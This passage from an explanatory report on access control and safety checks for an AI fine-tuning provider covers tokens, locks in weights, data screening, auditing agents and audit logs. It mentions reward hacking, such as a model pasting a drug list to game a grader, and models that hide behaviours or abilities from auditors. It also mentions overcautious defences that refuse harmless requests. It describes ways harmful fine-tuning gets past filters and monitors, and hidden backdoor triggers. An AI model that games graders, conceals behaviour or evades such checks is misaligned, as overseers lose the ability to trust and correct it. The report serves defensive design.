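| 9 | Adapter size is at most 8 | s₉ = H(s₈, caveat 9) |
| 10 | Training tokens are at most 32 million | s₁₀ = H(s₉, caveat 10) |
| 11 | Time is before 09:00 on 9 March | s₁₁ = H(s₁₀, caveat 11) |
| 12 | The company's personnel system confirms that Dana's contract is active | s₁₂ = H(s₁₁, caveat 12) |

Dana gets the number, all 12 caveats and s₁₂. The company does this on its own computer without contacting Marlow, which is the design's main advantage. With an access control list at Marlow, the company would have to ask someone with permission to edit the list.

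Dana might try to get more than the company gave her:

- She could delete caveats 9 to 12. The remaining token would need s₈ as its signature, and she can't work back from s₁₂ to s₈.
- She could change "at most 8" to "at most 16". Marlow would compute a different signature from the altered text and reject the token.
- She could add a caveat that says "adapter size is at most 64". Marlow would accept the signature, but every caveat has to hold, so the limit would still be 8.

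All of this depends on the company keeping s₈ to itself. If it forwards the original token in the same email, Dana can use that instead.

The two versions of the token have the same number, so together they allow only one job. If Dana runs her trial, Marlow will mark token 7401 as used, and the company will have to ask for another token before the full run. A provider that expects customers to delegate should issue a separate token for each job, or let caveat 1 allow several jobs.

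Caveat 12 relies on a system that Marlow doesn't run. Birgisson and colleagues consider such third-party caveats their main innovation. This one works as follows:

1. The company creates a new secret and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. Marlow can open one, because its key is s₁₁, which Marlow recomputes anyway. The personnel system can open the other, which also states the condition to check.
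2. When Dana wants to start the job, her software sends the second copy to the personnel system. If her contract is active, the system returns a small extra token signed with the secret, which might last ten minutes.
3. Dana's software ties the extra token to the main one and sends both to Marlow, which recovers the secret from its own copy and checks the signature.

Because the extra token is tied to its macaroon, a fake website that tricked Dana's software into handing over the token couldn't attach it to a different macaroon.

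The company can block Dana's job by ending her contract in the personnel system, which Marlow never communicates with. Tier 4 requires Marlow to verify everyone who trains, so Marlow included caveat 8, under which Dana still needs a hardware key and a place on the staff list. Without that caveat, the company could have given the token to people Marlow had never checked. A provider that lets customers delegate therefore has to put its own conditions into the token before handing it over.

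The mathematics behind macaroons is sound. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) defines security for them, and Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt proved three versions secure. The stronger objections are practical. Madden's (2024) reasons not to use macaroons include that they have no standard, that the library that serves as one is quirky and not widely liked, and that a team adopting them takes on the risks of an unfamiliar technology.

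Another drawback is that only the issuer can verify a macaroon. Verification needs K, which the issuer can't safely share because anyone with K can create tokens with any caveats they like. If Marlow rented computers from another company to run the training, that company couldn't check the token without also being able to forge one.

Public-key signatures avoid this because anyone can check them without being able to create them. Birgisson and colleagues preferred keyed hashes mainly because they are faster. On their test machine, a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds and a public-key signature took 458. That difference matters for a busy website but is negligible for a training job that runs for minutes or hours, so Marlow could use public-key signatures for training tokens and keyed hashes for sampling requests.

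### Partial versions at Amazon and OpenAI

Customers of Amazon's Restricted Model Packages use a trained model through a reference and never see the weights. The reference resembles a capability, but it only names the model and doesn't grant access to it. According to AWS, customers control who may use a package through IAM policies, Amazon's rules about what each user may do. A stranger who finds the reference in an email can't do anything with it, and a customer who wants to give a contractor access needs someone to change a policy, because sending her the reference isn't enough.

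When a customer submits a reference to a model for evaluation, Amazon's platform finds the weights internally and loads them. Like Tymshare's compiler, the platform can read files that the customer can't, so it has to check the customer's own permission every time.

OpenAI's Daybreak has a feature closer to the command Tymshare added. Approving an organization for reduced refusals doesn't change how a model responds, because the controls are off by default, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. For programs that call a model directly, an owner of the organization has to turn Daybreak on for a particular project, and each request has to use that project's key. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in an organization's default project, which avoids the problem with Tinker's Default project.

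Each request also has a setting for Daybreak. If a program omits it when calling GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies the standard safeguards, even if the customer is approved for Daybreak Red. Suppose the security company uses one project both to analyze malware and to summarize incoming email. It can request reduced refusals for the malware analysis and omit the setting for the email summaries, so that an attacker who hides instructions in an email reaches a model with the standard safeguards.

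This default doesn't hold for every model. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI tells customers who want standard safeguards to set the value to "standard". A programmer who assumed that omitting the setting was always safe could be wrong. It would be simpler if every model treated a missing setting as a request for standard safeguards.

The setting isn't a capability token, because its value is an ordinary word that anyone can type. Permission comes from the project and its key. A customer can't narrow the setting for a contractor by limiting the time or number of requests, the way the security company did for Dana. The setting does make a program choose when to use a risky right, which removes one cause of confused deputies.

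Hardy thought capabilities should be the foundation of a system, and warned that adding them to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. But Marlow still needs a list of who holds which grant, so the arrangement described earlier, with a list at the entrance and tokens inside, would suit it better. If the training service accepted only tokens, it would never need a general right to open customers' files.

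### Locks inside the weights

All these tokens depend on a server to check them, but a customer who has a copy of the weights can run the model without that server. Some researchers have therefore tried to build the check into the model, so that a copy is of limited use without a key.

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a method that puts the key in the prompt. The model is trained on each example twice, once with a key and the correct answer, and once with no key and a "blocked" marker. The method assumes that attackers can send any prompt but don't control a secret held on the server, so it isn't designed for weights that customers can download. Similar locks are also weak against further training. El Feghali and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others in which training on a small number of examples recovered password-locked abilities.

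Another approach damages the weights on purpose. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes methods that find a small set of weights the model depends on heavily and change them enough to make the model useless. The key records how to restore them. This protects a model from theft but can't create tiers, because people without the key can't use the model at all.

A secret key rearranges the tiered models of El Feghali and colleagues, and people without the key still get a working model. One of the key's swaps might exchange a neuron in the third layer with one in the ninth, and another might exchange two attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another. Because the key contains only positions, it takes up about 13 kilobytes for the 650-million-parameter model, while an adapter that could do a similar job would need about 11 megabytes.

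The training method keeps the two arrangements from interfering with each other. Pretraining updates the movable weights using only the keyed arrangement's errors, and updates the rest using errors from both arrangements. Because the public model's errors never adjust the movable weights, the public model learns not to rely on them, and later training on private material barely changes it. The method slows learning slightly, and the smaller model needs about 6 percent more training steps to match an ordinary one on public text.

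The method also supports several tiers, each with its own key. El Feghali and colleagues built a model with three tiers, which add German, then Turkish, then Spanish. A user in the third tier applies all three keys and gets all three languages, much as a senior role inherits the rights of the roles below it.

They tried three attacks, all on the small model that had memorized 400 invented biographies:

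- An attacker without the key trained the public model on half the biographies. After 100 passes over them it knew that half perfectly, but it had recovered none of the others.
- An attacker with part of the key applied the swaps they knew. Accuracy stayed near zero until they had more than 90 percent of the key.
- An attacker looked for the movable weights by their size. This worked moderately well, with an F1 score of about 0.54, but it didn't reveal which weights to swap with which.

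The first result is good evidence that the private facts don't leak, because a model that had never seen any of the biographies did equally well on both halves. But it was an easy test for the lock, since an attacker can't infer one invented person's salary from another's. Finding software flaws, by contrast, is a general skill, so learning from some examples helps with others.

A lock also can't stop someone from teaching the public model a skill from scratch. El Feghali and colleagues needed only 500 training steps on Alpaca, a public dataset, to make the keyed version good at following instructions. Someone without the key could presumably do much the same to the public version. An approved user could also apply the key and publish the rearranged weights, which would work for anyone.

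This kind of lock is therefore better at protecting a company's private facts than at withholding a skill that people can learn from public material. El Feghali and colleagues warn that they have no cryptographic proof of security and that an attacker with more computing power might search for the swaps systematically.

Marlow never exports weights, so it could use a simpler method and remove the dangerous ability before a customer starts training. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model for this. They added small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive field. During pretraining, text about virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the shared weights. The provider can then switch any module on or off:

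layer output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if the provider includes that module and 0 if it doesn't. Marlow could train the hospital's adapter on a model without the cybersecurity module, and the security company's adapter on a model with it. This would give Marlow the two versions that Shah and colleagues recommended from one pretraining run.

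Roland and colleagues compared the modular method with the most reliable alternative, pretraining a separate model for each group of customers without the text that group shouldn't learn from. Each model's score was the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the same text equally well. In a test on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on story categories whose module was on, and the separate models scored 0.96. On one category that both were meant to lack, the scores were 0.61 and 0.65. Neither is close to zero because children's stories have so much in common. The modular method also came close to separate models on real text about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

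They then tried to restore the missing abilities by fine-tuning. Models without a module resisted about as well as models that had never seen the text, and much better than models that had learned the material and then been trained to forget it. But the attacker in this test had only about half a million training tokens. Marlow's tier 2 allows ten times as many and tier 3 allows 400 times as many, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to produce part of an ability even in a model that never saw the text. If the retailer uploaded malware instead of emails, the missing module would slow the model's learning, but Marlow would still need to find the malware.

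## Checking training jobs and finished models

A valid token shows that the security company is allowed to train on an approved file with approved settings. The resulting model may still be unsafe, so Marlow has to approve each finished model separately. Marlow can screen the data, enforce limits on the settings, protect the model's safety during training, test the finished model, and monitor its use.

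### Screening the data

The simplest screen runs a content classifier over the uploaded examples. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a screen for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. The customer gets a message naming the categories and pays nothing.

A filter like this can stop openly harmful files, especially with other checks behind it. But the 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes a harmful job that got past four layers of defence on GPT-4: data screening, added safety examples, tests after training, and classifiers on the model's answers.

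Filters do worst when each example looks harmless by itself. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation tool on eight harmful datasets, and it flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset, where 1 percent of the examples were harmful, it flagged only harmless ones.

*DataShield* (2026) proposes screening training examples by their effect on the model instead of their content. After fine-tuning on harmless data, models could still recognize a harmful request but were more willing to comply with it. The method therefore finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to compliance and measures how far each example would push the model in that direction. A provider could remove the examples that would push it furthest before training starts.

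A screen can also block legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, told a Microsoft forum that her organization's training job failed because the screen had flagged 70 violent examples, even though the organization had approval to change its content filters. It needed those examples to build a classifier. Marlow's screen should therefore take account of the customer's grant, since malware is expected in the security company's data but would be alarming in the retailer's.

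### Enforcing limits on settings

Settings are easier to check than data because software only has to compare numbers. If a tier 3 customer asks for a learning rate of 0.0001, Marlow's service rejects the job.

The limits have to cover every setting that affects how much training changes the model. The earlier formula for an adapted layer, W + BA, leaves out a scaling factor. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the adapter's contribution as (α/r)BA, where r is the adapter size and α is another hyperparameter. Doubling α doubles the change that the same B and A make to the layer. If Marlow limited the learning rate and adapter size but let customers choose α, customers could partly get around the limits by raising it, so Marlow should set α itself.

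Limits on settings can't catch harmful data that a customer trains on at ordinary settings.

### Protecting safety during training

The common remedy of mixing safety examples into the customer's data works well only when little of that data is harmful. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The finished model gave unsafe answers to 3.1 percent of harmful prompts when 5 percent of the customer's data was harmful, and to 37.5 percent when 25 percent was harmful.

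Yi and colleagues blame a conflict between the two sets of examples. At each training step, the customer's examples push the weights in one direction and the safety examples push them in another. The two directions hardly conflict when the customer's data is harmless, but they increasingly oppose each other as the share of harmful data rises. SafeGrad removes the opposing part of the customer's push:

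1. Compute the customer's direction, *u*, and the safety direction, *s*.
2. If u · s is negative, the two conflict, so replace u with u − (u · s / |s|²) s.
3. Add s, and change the weights in the combined direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, the customer's data pushes them by (−2, 3), and the safety examples push them by (1, 0). Then u · s = −2, so SafeGrad changes the customer's push to (0, 3). Adding the safety push gives (1, 3). The customer's data still moves the second weight by 3 but no longer moves the first weight against the safety examples.

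Yi and colleagues trained Gemma to classify film reviews, using data that was 5 to 25 percent harmful. On average, SafeGrad reduced unsafe answers from 49.36 to 4.02 percent, while accuracy on the reviews fell only from 94.29 to 93.71 percent. Its main drawback was that it needed more computing resources. In one comparison, it used 27.71 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, against 7.32 for ordinary training. A lighter version used about twice as many gigabyte-hours as ordinary training, but gave unsafe answers 11.70 percent of the time, compared with 4.40 percent for the full method.

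In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) also measured whether such defences make a model refuse too often. Their best method, replay, stores safety prompts with the original model's raw predictions and penalizes the new model for drifting from those predictions. Another method, distillation, keeps the new model's internal activity on the customer's examples close to the original model's, and needs no safety data. They tested both methods on Llama 2 7B, which they trained to solve maths problems.

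| Training method | Harmful requests that succeeded, with 10% harmful data | The same, with 20% harmful data | Maths score (10%) | Harmless requests refused (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 83.3% | 22.4 | 1.3% |
| Replay | 2.3% | 3.5% | 20.8 | 14.4% |
| Distillation | 2.7% | 55.6% | 20.4 | 3.0% |

The last column covers harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a physician's question about a lethal dose. A hospital would soon notice if a model refused one in seven of these. Distillation caused far fewer needless refusals, but it failed badly when the share of harmful data doubled. Yi and colleagues did not measure needless refusals for SafeGrad, so a provider should do so before adopting it.

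Alssum and colleagues also tried a method that removes the conflict but doesn't add the safety push, and 16.6 percent of harmful requests still succeeded. The extra steps in SafeGrad may explain its better result, although the models and tasks were different. Both teams used small models and openly harmful data, so their results provide little evidence about data that looks innocent.

### When the customer writes the training loop

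These defences work only if the provider runs the training loop. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes another defence of this kind, explicitly assumes that the provider has full control over fine-tuning. A tier 4 customer who writes their own loop can leave out any safety examples that Marlow's loop would add. Data screening is also harder, because there may never be a complete file to check in advance.

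Marlow's servers still update the weights, so Marlow could build SafeGrad's correction into that step. But this would alter every update, and could spoil the work of an honest customer whose method depends on exact updates.

Marlow could also make the original model harder to damage before any customer trains it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a defence that the provider applies once, during its own safety training. It needs no access to the customer's data and no change to the training service, so it would still be in place when a customer writes the training loop. But a long custom run could presumably weaken it, so testing the finished model remains Marlow's main protection.

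Customers with a custom loop or a private reward function see the model's answers while it is still training, so Marlow needs to check those answers as well as test the final model. Similarly, when a customer pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job, OpenAI saves a snapshot of the model, which has to pass a safety screening before the customer can use it.

### Testing before release

OpenAI tests finished models in 13 categories, including hate, violence and instructions for self-harm. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories caused the block. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and keeps only a record of whether it can be deployed.

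Microsoft's customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have customized their content filters. If Marlow had the same rule, the security company's model could fail for discussing malware, even though Marlow had approved this. Marlow should set a separate threshold for the safeguard it has loosened and leave the other thresholds unchanged.

Safety tests also don't show whether the model does its job. OpenAI warns that a model can learn to exploit a grader and get high scores without being correct. The hospital's reward function checks that every drug in the notes appears in the summary, so a model could get a full score by pasting in the whole drug list. The release approver has to read some summaries to catch this.

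A provider's tests can also go wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model trained on a dataset about planning data analysis had passed the safety evaluations, but a new model trained on the same data with the same settings failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again. A provider should rerun a surprising failure before suspecting the customer.

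A more basic weakness of a fixed set of questions is that it can miss behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger will never see the hidden behavior.

### Auditing agents

A tester who has seen the training data can guess what to look for. Egler, Schulman and Carlini built an AI agent that tests fine-tuned models this way. (Schulman works at Thinking Machines, which sells Tinker.) The agent can read the training data, summarize the whole dataset, run code, and query both the original model and the fine-tuned one. It can also run a set of 330 harmful prompts, either as written or adapted to anything suspicious it has found in the data. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider chooses the score at which a job is flagged.

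They tested the agent on eight kinds of harmful job, all designed to get past a content filter, and on five harmless models. They ran more than 1,400 audits, 20 for each model with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that led to a flag when the threshold allowed either no false alarms or a 1 percent false alarm rate.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
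|---|---|---|
| Both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Fixed harmful prompts | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data, both models and adapted prompts | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Data and both models, with ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The best detection rate was 56.2 percent, so an attacker would still get through almost half the time. But that is far better than the rate with the fixed prompts alone, and the agent with all the tools caught every kind of harmful job at least once.

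More tools didn't always help, because a skilled auditor can get even a harmless model to misbehave. Some false alarms had a real basis, since harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. Other false alarms would concern a hospital. For example, the agent gave high risk scores to a harmless model trained on data about proteins and disease because it thought the data contained false medical information.

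The 1 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 5 percent, or higher for kinds of data that Egler and colleagues didn't include. The detection rate may also be out of date because they used Claude Sonnet 4. A current model might do better, though attackers can use current models too. Their attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a more skilled attacker might succeed.

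A simple audit costs about $1, while the average training job in the study cost $120, so price is not a reason to skip the audit.

### Later methods

*AuditBench* (2026) is a harder test, with 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained not to admit them. It found that tools that work well on their own often fail to help an auditing agent.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They first trained hundreds of models to have known behaviors, then trained one adapter to make all of them report those behaviors correctly. An agent using the adapter identified the hidden behavior in 59 percent of AuditBench audits, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool.

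They also tried it on nine models from one covert class of harmful fine-tuning and succeeded 57.8 percent of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable to Egler and colleagues' 56.2 percent, because a success here means that any of five guesses is right, and there is no accompanying false-alarm rate. In a separate test, 33 percent of the answers from models that deliberately hid their abilities mentioned such hiding, compared with 15.8 percent of the answers from AuditBench models, which conceal other behaviors but not their abilities. The method is promising for tier 4 because it doesn't need the customer's data.

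Bao and colleagues' method, TRACE, doesn't even need to run the model. The provider trains some reference copies of the original model on harmful data and others on harmless data, and averages how the weights changed in each group. It then describes a customer's model as a mixture of the two averages:

weight change ≈ a × (average harmful change) + b × (average harmless change)

score = a / (a + b)

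If the best fit has a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the score is 0.25. Across four test settings, a harmful model scored higher than a harmless one between 91 and 100 percent of the time. The method could also tell a model that had learned to answer harmful prompts from one that had learned to refuse the same prompts. For triggered behavior, however, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that the harmful model scored higher only 72 percent of the time, even when the reference models had hidden triggers too.

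### How many flags are right

Even a good auditor produces mostly false alarms if harmful jobs are rare. Suppose Marlow's customers run 10,000 jobs a month and 10 of them are harmful. At Egler and colleagues' best rates, the auditor catches about 6 of the harmful jobs (10 × 0.562) and also flags about 100 harmless ones (9,990 × 0.01). About one flag in twenty points to a harmful job, and about four harmful jobs are missed.

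| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | Caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% |

The auditor is equally accurate in every row. If the true false-alarm rate were 5 percent, the auditor would flag about 500 harmless jobs in the first row, and only one flag in ninety would be right. Marlow therefore shouldn't ban a customer over a single flag.

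If each flag takes a reviewer three hours, the 106 flags in the first row take about 317 hours a month, which is full-time work for two people. Tiers let Marlow spend that time where it matters more. Suppose the same 10,000 jobs divide like this:

| | Jobs | Harmful | Caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 | 9,000 | 3 | 1.7 | 90 | 2% |
| Tier 3 | 900 | 3 | 1.7 | 9 | 16% |
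| Tier 4 | 100 | 4 | 2.2 | 1 | 70% |

If people review only the flags from tiers 3 and 4, they have about 14 to check, which takes roughly 42 hours. They still see about 4 of the 6 harmful jobs that the auditor catches. The split between tiers is invented, and careful verification might keep attackers out of tier 4. Reviewers would still save time, because the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the number of jobs, and the upper tiers have few.

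Marlow can't ignore the 92 flags in tier 2, but software can handle most of them. It could hold each flagged model, run ten more audits for roughly $10, and send the job to a person only if the pooled result is still bad. This would remove many false alarms caused by chance. It would help less with data that misleads the auditor every time, and some harmful jobs would slip through at this stage.

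### Monitoring a model in use

Monitoring can catch harmful behavior that testing missed. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that check end users' inputs and the model's outputs for harmful content. AWS doesn't store the text or let staff read it. If the classifiers find signs of a violation, AWS may ask the customer about its use of the model, and may suspend a customer that doesn't respond or comply.

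This suits a hospital because its patients would not want Marlow's staff to read their notes. But a classifier can classify only text it can interpret, and it won't flag a fluent summary that gives the wrong dose.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor built separately for each fine-tuned model. It finds the main directions in which training changed the weights, then flags prompts that cause unusual activity in those directions. In a test on models trained to forget certain material, it flagged between 36 and 95 percent of questions about that material, with false alarms on at most 1.79 percent of ordinary prompts. If the hospital's 600 physicians each made ten requests a day, that rate would produce about 107 false alarms daily, which could be a burden. Marlow would do better to look for repeated flags from one account than to investigate every flag.

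### Checks for each tier

Tier 1 customers can't train, so Marlow only has to monitor their use. For the others, it could combine the checks like this:

| | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Content filter | Filter adjusted to the stated purpose, plus a scan for harmless-looking examples that weaken safety | Same as tier 3, applied to each batch if the customer writes the loop |
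| Settings | Presets only | Software rejects values outside the limits | Same as tier 3 |
| During training | Replay of safety examples | Same, plus a test for needless refusals | Same if Marlow runs the loop; otherwise, checks on answers and checkpoints as training proceeds |
| Before release | Fixed tests and one audit; more audits if flagged | Fixed tests and one audit; a person reviews any flag | Ten pooled audits, a comparison of weights, and a person who tests every model |
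| In use | Automated classifiers | Automated classifiers | Classifiers and a monitor made for that model |

Tier 4 gets the most testing because its customers can avoid the most checks during training. With only 100 such jobs a month, Marlow can have a person test every model.

If the auditor flags the hospital's job, a reviewer may need to read patients' notes to find out why. Marlow should specify in the grant who would do this before training starts. For instance, the hospital's release approver, who is already cleared to read the notes, could examine the flagged examples while Marlow's reviewer tests the model with invented patients.

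## Keeping audit trails and withdrawing access

Marlow's checks will miss some harmful jobs, so Marlow must be able to find out what happened and withdraw the access that made it possible. Both tasks depend on an audit trail, a protected record of who did what to which object, when, and under which grant.

### The record of one job

Suppose Ruth trains a new version of the hospital's summary adapter. Marlow's service fills in most of the record automatically:

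| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | 20318, started 2 April at 10:12 |
| Person | Ruth, as training engineer |
| Organization and project | The hospital, discharge summaries |
| Grant and token | Tier 3 grant, ending 30 June; token 7519 |
| Base model | Marlow's current model |
| Dataset | Hash 41be…, 20,000 summaries with their notes |
| Settings | Learning rate 0.00002, adapter size 16, two passes, 100 million training tokens |
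| Reward code | Drug-list check, version 6, hash c07a… |
| Parent checkpoint | S1, an earlier trial |
| Child checkpoints | S2 (halfway), S3 (final) |
| Test results | Fixed tests passed; audit risk score 2 out of 10 |
| Approver | Omar, for S3 only, on 4 April |

A month later, a physician notices that a draft summary tells a patient with arthritis to take methotrexate every day. The correct schedule is once a week, and daily doses can kill. Marlow and the hospital work back from the draft:

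1. The ward's software stored a request number with the draft. Marlow's usage log shows that this request went to checkpoint S3.
2. S3 came from job 20318.
3. Ruth started that job with token 7519, under the hospital's tier 3 grant, and Omar approved S3.
4. The hospital hashes its copy of the training file and gets 41be…, so this is the file Ruth used. A search finds 14 summaries in which someone had typed "daily" instead of "weekly".
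5. Version 6 of the reward function checked that each drug appeared in the summary, but ignored the dose.

This was an honest mistake, so Marlow withdraws S3 and leaves the grant in place. If someone else had used Ruth's login to start the job while she was on holiday, Marlow would instead suspend the login and look for everything else the intruder had done with it.

The trace would fail at step 4 if the hospital had deleted the training file, because a hash can identify a file but can't recreate it. It would fail at step 1 if Marlow had logged only "the hospital's summary model", which might refer to S3 one week and a newer checkpoint the next. None of these steps requires Marlow to store the prompt or the draft.

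Thinking Machines built part of this chain into Tinker by assigning every checkpoint to a training run, every run to a session, and every session to a project. Only the person who created a session can run training steps in it, so the session also identifies who trained the model.

### Making the log tamper-evident

An intruder, or a Marlow employee with something to hide, might try to change the record. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It resembles the chain of signatures in a macaroon, but uses no secret key. If Xᵢ is entry number i, and ‖ means "joined to", then

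Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is a short fingerprint of the log through entry i. If someone alters entry 5, C₅ and every later fingerprint change.

Marlow could still alter entry 5 and recompute all the later fingerprints. To catch this, someone outside Marlow must hold an old fingerprint. If the hospital saved C₉₀₀ last month, Marlow can't produce an altered history that leads to the same C₉₀₀. Crosby and Wallach (2009) base their design on this idea in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They assume that the log's keeper can't be trusted and that at least one outside auditor is honest. They also stress that a log isn't tamper-evident if nobody examines it.

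Hash chains are slow to check. To prove that a particular entry is in a log of a million entries, Marlow would have to supply a hash for every later entry. For an entry chosen at random, that averages 500,000 hashes, or 16 megabytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

A Merkle tree is much faster. Marlow hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing until a single root hash remains. Suppose the log has eight entries and the hospital, which has saved the root, wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. Marlow sends entry 3 and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The hospital hashes entry 3, combines it with the three hashes in order, and checks that the result matches its saved root.

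A proof for a log of n entries needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the log adds only one hash. For a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach adapted the tree to a log that is still growing, where a proof needs at most two hashes per level, or 1,280 bytes for a million entries. In a test with 80 million events, their proofs took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

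Their design allows a second kind of proof, which compares an old root with a new one to show that the new log still contains every entry in the old log. This catches a keeper who replaces past entries. A dishonest keeper might also show different versions of the log to different customers, so Marlow should publish one root for everyone each day.

Logging is fast enough for Marlow. The 2009 prototype could record 1,750 events a second, and Marlow's 10,000 jobs a month amount to about one every four minutes.

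The tree can prove that nobody has changed an entry since Marlow wrote it, but not that the entry was true. For example, if an intruder uses Ruth's login, the log will show the intruder's actions under Ruth's name.

### The Storm-0558 intrusion

Customers also have to be able to read the log. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

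The hackers had stolen a signing key, the secret Microsoft used to sign the tokens that show a user has logged in. They could use it to forge a token for any account it covered. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed. That same year, it stopped replacing such keys altogether, because replacing them by hand had contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no system to warn staff that an active key was too old. A separate flaw also let tokens signed with the consumer key open business and government mailboxes.

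The US State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. On 15 June the department's security team saw unusual access to its mail. The next day, a rule the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which recorded access to mailboxes. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium service.

The US Commerce Department didn't have the premium service. On 23 June, Microsoft told the department that it was a victim and switched on the extra logging, but this captured only new activity. Microsoft initially dated the theft of Commerce data to 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed that the hackers had first got in on 6 June.

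Microsoft's own logs also had gaps. The company investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, but when the Board finished its review nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had got it. In September 2023, Microsoft published a post giving a probable explanation. By November it had told the Board that it had no evidence for an important part of the explanation, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024.

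In July 2023, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that it would give standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other kinds of log at no extra cost. It also said it would keep these customers' logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, later announced that Microsoft would turn on the new logs automatically for federal agencies, whichever licence they had.

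Access to the logs alone would not have been enough for most victims. The Board heard that few organizations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail. The State Department's rules drew on three years of experience, and its team investigated the alerts even though the rule behind them had produced false alarms before. A hospital with a three-person data team can't do the same. Marlow should therefore give every tier its full log for free and add ready-made alerts for events such as a training job that starts at night from an unfamiliar network.

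Microsoft's system had also accepted tokens that Microsoft never issued. The Board recommends that companies record each token they issue and reject any not on record. Marlow's macaroons already work this way, because Marlow looks up a separate key for each token number. If Marlow switched to public-key signatures for training tokens, a thief who stole its single signing key could forge tokens for every customer, so Marlow would need a list of the tokens it had issued.

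### Who may read the log, and for how long

The hospital's administrator should see every audit log entry about the hospital, including those that record Marlow's own staff opening its data. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends this for cloud companies. Thinking Machines Lab gives Tinker's administrators an interface for retrieving their audit log.

Marlow's investigators need to read data across customers, and the log should record each time they do. Anthropic applies this rule to the conversations it keeps from its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag, and the system logs each access in an entry the reviewers can't suppress or change.

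The Board recommends that cloud companies keep logs of access to customers' data for at least six months. It also recommends keeping logs about a signing key for the key's active life plus at least two years, and ten years for some of the most valuable logs. In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, but the Board heard that the hackers might have started earlier. Logs were typically kept for only 30 days, so records of any earlier access may no longer have existed.

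Marlow can keep each job record until two years after the last model descended from that job is gone, because the records are small and contain no patients' notes. Prompts and answers are far more sensitive, and Marlow should keep them for weeks at most.

Deleting expired entries would normally break a hash chain. Crosby and Wallach solve this by storing the log as a hash tree and putting a "keep" flag on each entry that must stay. Any group in the tree that contains a flagged entry also carries the flag. The log's keeper can then delete whole unflagged groups, leaving only their hashes, and an auditor can confirm that no flagged entry has disappeared. In one test, they removed 98 percent of the entries and 95 percent of the tree.

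### Customers who want nothing kept

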